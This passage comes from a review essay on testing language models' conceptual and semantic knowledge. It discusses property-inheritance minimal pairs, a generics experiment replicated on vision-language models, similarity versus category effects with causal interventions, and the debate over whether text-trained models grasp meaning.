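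Repeating the COMPS comparison on a model that reasons before answering is harder than it sounds. The original method scores "can fly" immediately after "Therefore, a wug", which leaves no room for reasoning. In the question format, the model first writes a chain of reasoning, and its answer depends on what that chain contains. As *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out, the probability of an answer is then a sum over all the chains the model might write:

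p(answer | question) = sum over chains of p(chain | question) × p(answer | question, chain)

Suppose a model writes a sound chain of reasoning 90% of the time and then gives "gek", the right answer, a probability of 0.99. The other 10% of the time its reasoning is confused, and it gives "gek" only 0.20. Its overall probability for "gek" is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.91. If the experimenter skips the reasoning and scores "gek" straight after the question, the result might be 0.50, and the model would seem to be guessing. There are too many possible chains to add up, so experimenters have to estimate the sum from a sample.

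Another option is to let the model reason once and then score the possible answers, as *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) does for medical diagnoses. The resulting probabilities describe the model's preference given that chain of reasoning. If the chain ends with "so the gek has a flat tail", they mostly show that the model's answer is consistent with what it has just written. Turning the reasoning off doesn't fully solve the problem either, since models often keep thinking when told not to, according to *Thinking Inertia* (2026).

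A log-probability comparison gives the same result every time it is run on the same input, but a model that writes out its answer can be right on one try and wrong on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a prompt. One wrong answer from a current model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

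## What do human data and internal analysis add to behavioural evidence?

COMPS assumes that if a wug is a robin, a good reasoner will conclude that the wug can fly, even when the text also mentions penguins. Nobody had checked whether people reason this well on the items with distractors, which Misra and colleagues list as a limitation. They also call behavioural evaluation, at its core, "a correlational endeavor". An experimenter who swaps two sentences learns how the swap affects the output, but hasn't intervened on the model's internals, so several different internal processes could explain the same result.

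They answer the first point by saying that COMPS doesn't compare models with people. They argue that a model should know facts about everyday things and apply them to new ones, and that this standard is "to a certain extent" independent of what humans do. This seems right for judging whether a model is reliable, because picking the wrong creature is a mistake even if people make it too. But the defence can't support a claim that models are like or unlike people. Only human responses to the same items could show whether GPT-J's preference for the creature mentioned last is foreign to human readers or an exaggerated form of a slip they make when they read quickly.

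### Repeating an experiment on children

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* compares models directly with people. "Bears are daxable" is a generic, a generalisation about a kind that tolerates exceptions. Meeting one unfriendly dog, for example, does little to change the belief that dogs are friendly. No known language has a word that marks generics, yet children produce them before sentences with "all". In 2002, Susan Gelman, Jon Star and Jonathan Flukes told four-year-olds and adults that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had a new property, and asked whether a particular bear had it. Participants extended the property most after "all bears", less after "bears" and least after "some bears".

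Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on vision-language models, because the original used pictures. They also repeated its pretests to make the comparison "species-fair". The term comes from the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who argued in 2020 that people and machines can both fail a test because of its incidental demands rather than because they lack the ability. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), which Firestone co-wrote, describes a test that was unfair to people. Listeners often couldn't write down synthetic speech commands that software recognised easily, but many could tell the commands from similar noise, or finish a common phrase that a command began. Minimal pairs can similarly reveal knowledge that free responses to open questions miss.

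The first pretest checked whether ten models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, could recognise what was in a picture. The team used five photographs from each of 1,222 categories and asked four yes/no questions about each photograph. One question named the thing in the picture, and three named similar things that weren't there, such as a cougar and a panda for an aardvark. A model got credit for a category only if it answered all 20 questions correctly. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored highest, at 66%, and LLaVA 1.5 scored lowest, at 15%. LLaVA often answered yes to whatever the question named. It identified the right thing in all five photographs for 97.5% of categories, but rejected the similar alternatives in all five for only 26.6%.

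The other pretest covered "all" and "some". One kind of item describes 20 blocks, all of them red, and asks whether all of the blocks are red. Many models scored at or below chance on these items because they were biased towards "no". Without the pretest, researchers could have mistaken this bias for a tendency not to extend a property from all bears to one bear. Only the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL were close to perfect on every type of question, with text and with images. But the answer to every question containing "some" is yes, so a model could get these right by answering yes whenever that word appears.

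The two Qwen3 models went on to the main experiment, which used 50 kinds of living thing and 50 kinds of object that both models had identified perfectly. A typical item pairs a picture of a bear with the question of whether it has the T9 hormone, given that all bears do. A text-only version uses the phrase "my bear" instead of the picture. With ten invented properties and four phrasings, the experiment had 60,000 items with pictures and 12,000 without.

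Both models showed the human order, giving "Yes" the largest share of probability after "all", less after the generic and least after "some", with or without pictures. The score after a generic was lower for objects than for living things, which fits the fact that people mostly use generics about animals. As far as the team knows, though, nobody has run the human experiment with objects.

The result is encouraging but modest. The team compared the models' order with a published one rather than collecting new human responses. A model that can use "all" and "some" correctly should score "all" higher, so the new finding is that the generic falls between them. The models may treat generics as generalisations with exceptions, but a model split between reading "bears" as "all bears" and as "some bears" would also give the generic an intermediate score. The two successful models belong to the same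 family, so their results are hardly independent.

### Looking at the vectors

Padmanabhan and colleagues then examined whether the distinction also appears inside the models. They fed in only the premises, without the question, and recorded the vector for the last token at each layer, or stage of processing. The vectors for "all bears" and "some bears" might differ just because the words do, so the team added a second wording for each meaning: "every bear" for "all bears", "certain bears" for "some bears", and "a bear is daxable" for the generic. If the vectors reflected only wording, the six types of sentence should form six separate clusters.

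These vectors have too many dimensions to plot, so the team used principal components analysis to find the directions in which they varied most, and kept the top two. In the 8-billion-parameter model, sentences began to group by meaning around layer 13 of 36. By layer 18, the two wordings of each meaning overlapped heavily and the three meanings were clearly separated.

Wording alone can't explain that pattern. But the model may not use the grouping when it answers the question about the bear, since a network can encode a distinction that has no effect on its output. To test for a causal effect, researchers could change the vector, for instance by moving a "some" premise into the "all" group, and check whether "Yes" became more probable. The team didn't do this and says its results have no causal implications. One obstacle is finding the relevant part of the vector without building the distinction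 into the search. The team also cites a warning that simplified, low-dimensional views can favour some kinds of features over others.

The team uses the contravariance principle, a working hypothesis developed by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, to argue that similar behaviour matters even though children and these models learn so differently. The harder a problem is, the more constraints it imposes and the fewer solutions it has, so two systems that solve a hard problem probably resemble each other in the ways that matter for solving it. Generics have long puzzled philosophers and linguists, so agreement on them would be more informative than agreement on an easier problem.

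This argument works only if the test is as hard as the problem. Putting three scores in the right order is much easier than explaining generics, and many mechanisms could produce that order. Padmanabhan and colleagues use the principle only as a reason to study these two models further. They draw no conclusions about human cognition, especially because the models have learned from orders of magnitude more data than any person.

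### Category or similarity?

Rodriguez and colleagues did run a causal test, on a question that COMPS had left open. COMPS treats inheritance as depending only on category membership, but people are less strict. In 1998, Steven Sloman showed that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. He concluded that they might be judging similarity rather than consulting a stored hierarchy of categories.

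To separate the two explanations, Rodriguez and colleagues needed pairs where similarity doesn't match category membership. They collected 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members, and as many pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were very similar to the category and half were very dissimilar. The team measured similarity in two ways, using text and using people's choices of the odd one out among three things. On the measure based on people's choices, a bee is more similar to the category "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

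The four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly. On average they favoured "Yes" for members, even dissimilar ones, and "No" for non-members. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which leaned towards "Yes" for non-members that were similar on the human-based measure. When the question asked about a different property from the one in the premise, the models preferred "No" 83% to 98% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing whenever two nouns were related.

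The "Yes" scores also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 on the human-based measure and 0.26 to 0.42 on the text-based one. Part of that correlation must come from category membership, since members are generally more similar to their category than non-members are. But similar non-members also got higher scores than dissimilar ones, which membership can't explain.

For the causal test, suppose one prompt asks whether orchids are daxable given that birds are, and another asks the same about robins. The right answer is no for orchids and yes for robins. The researchers run the model on the robin prompt, copy part of its internal vector, and paste it into the run on the orchid prompt. If that part carries the information that the thing asked about belongs to the category in the premise, the answer about orchids should change to yes. A method called distributed alignment search learns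 which part of the vector to copy. Its score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which copying produces the predicted answer.

At the best location in each model, the score was 80% to 90%. In the two models the team describes in most detail, the copied information had its strongest effect around the last token of the second noun, from about layer 10. Because the method involves training, it might find an effect where none exists. To check for this, the team replaced "Yes" and "No" with the arbitrary words "chart" and "view", and the scores were lower.

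The team then tested whether the copied part carried category membership alone, using dissimilar members and similar non-members, where membership and similarity conflict. The score fell from 80–85% to 63–67% with the human-based measure, but by only 3 to 5 points with the text-based measure. In another version, the method learned only from similar members and dissimilar non-members, so it could have relied on either membership or similarity. Its score then dropped substantially on the conflicting pairs in all four models, which suggests it had relied more on similarity.

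Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of information are "fundamentally entangled" in these models. The intervention shows that the copied part affects the answer, which the bears study couldn't show for its clusters. But "fundamentally" may be too strong, given how much the drop depends on the measure of similarity.

They also write that their findings cast doubt on earlier work, including COMPS, that assumed inheritance by category alone. An apparent failure of inheritance could be the kind of similarity effect that people show. The nonce words in COMPS partly protect against this, because a model has no information about a wug that would make it a typical or an odd robin. Similarity also can't explain why GPT-J did so much worse when the distractor came just before the conclusion, since the animals were the same in both orders.

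Sloman's participants never saw pairs like birds and bats, which are similar although neither is a kind of the other. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest testing people on such pairs. Perhaps category membership determines whether a property carries over at all, and similarity how strongly.

### Using models to predict human results

In *Hypothesis generation as a bridge between Human and Machine CogSci*, a talk in Amsterdam in April 2026, Misra argued that researchers need to connect studies of models with studies of people before language models can deliver the insights into human language that many hope for. One way to do this is to use models to generate predictions specific enough to test in the lab. Researchers then use models to decide what to test on people, instead of checking whether the models reproduce known results.

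The example in the talk comes from *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), which Misra wrote with Najoung Kim, a linguist at Boston University. English speakers can say "She gave me the ball" or "She gave the ball to me", but some verbs allow only one of these patterns. Misra and Kim used small LMs trained on speech addressed to children to study when a learner who has encountered a new verb in one pattern will extend it to the other. The models first had to pass precondition tests, including one of whether they treated an invented word such as "pilk" as a verb, and then reproduce known results from experiments with children. Misra and Kim then simulated experiments that nobody had run, teaching a model a new verb in a single sentence and measuring the probability of the other pattern.

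The models extended the new verb to the other construction more readily when the sentence that introduced it used the order English speakers tend to prefer, with short, definite phrases and pronouns before long, indefinite ones. "She pilked a ball with stars to me" reverses this order, so a learner might reason that the speaker would have said "pilked me a ball with stars" if the verb allowed it. The first phrase after the verb also had more influence than the second. Misra and Kim have designed experiments to test both predictions on children, but these have not been run, so the results describe only the models.

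Misra and Kim do not claim that children and LMs generalise by the same mechanism, because systems that work very differently can behave alike. This is a more cautious starting point than the contravariance principle. Their method doesn't need the mechanisms to match, because the hypothesis fails if children don't behave as predicted, whatever mechanism the model used.

Kim developed the broader argument in a November 2025 lecture to the Society for Language Development, "Whence insights? The value of delineating human and machine CogSci". In a post that Misra shared, she said the lecture synthesised several years of thinking, which she had recently made more concrete with Misra and Aditya Yedetore. In a later talk, *Language Models for Language Sciences*, Kim (2026) argued that such bridges are necessary for insights from models to go beyond "mere associative inferences".

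Oh and Linzen argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026) that mainstream models are becoming less useful for studying how people predict upcoming words. Training small models on child-directed speech, as Misra and Kim did, is one way to keep a simulated learner closer to a human one.

### Where this work stands in the debate on understanding

Some researchers hold that no behavioural test could show that a text-trained model understands language. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, meaning marks or sounds, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to convey, which involves things outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns the patterns in their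 messages, and starts replying in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other person asks how to fight off an attacking bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) disagree in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, arguing that LMs probably capture important parts of meaning because a concept gets its meaning largely from how it relates to other concepts. On this view, knowing what a model was trained on isn't enough to rule out meaning, and one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

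Rodriguez and colleagues cite both papers when they describe property inheritance as a way to "diagnose meaning-sensitivities" in LMs, which is a narrower aim than deciding whether models understand. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns the inferences a word supports, from referential semantics, which concerns what it refers to. Misra's tests mostly address inferential semantics. If a model infers from "a wug is a robin" that a wug can fly, that is some evidence for the role-based view. It doesn't answer Bender and Koller's objection, which is about the connection between words and the world. The bears study includes pictures, but its models learned from images as well as text, so their success can't show what models can learn from form alone.

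Kyle Mahowald, who has worked with Misra on property inheritance, distinguished two kinds of competence in a 2024 paper with colleagues. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also draws on factual knowledge and reasoning. They argued that LMs had become good at formal competence but remained uneven at functional competence, and warned against taking fluent language as proof of thought. Misra's conceptual minimal pairs fit this division because knowing the grammar isn't enough to choose between the two sentences. The bears study involves both kinds, since it tests how a small change in linguistic form affects what a model infers about a bear.

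Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, are more optimistic about what LMs can teach linguists. They reject both the view that LMs are irrelevant to human language and the view that LMs make linguistic theory unnecessary. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite them on contravariance, and the treatment of LMs as "animal models" in Misra's work is close to their position. But Misra and Kim write that the hoped-for insights "have not necessarily materialized yet", because much research so far has confirmed results that already existed for people.
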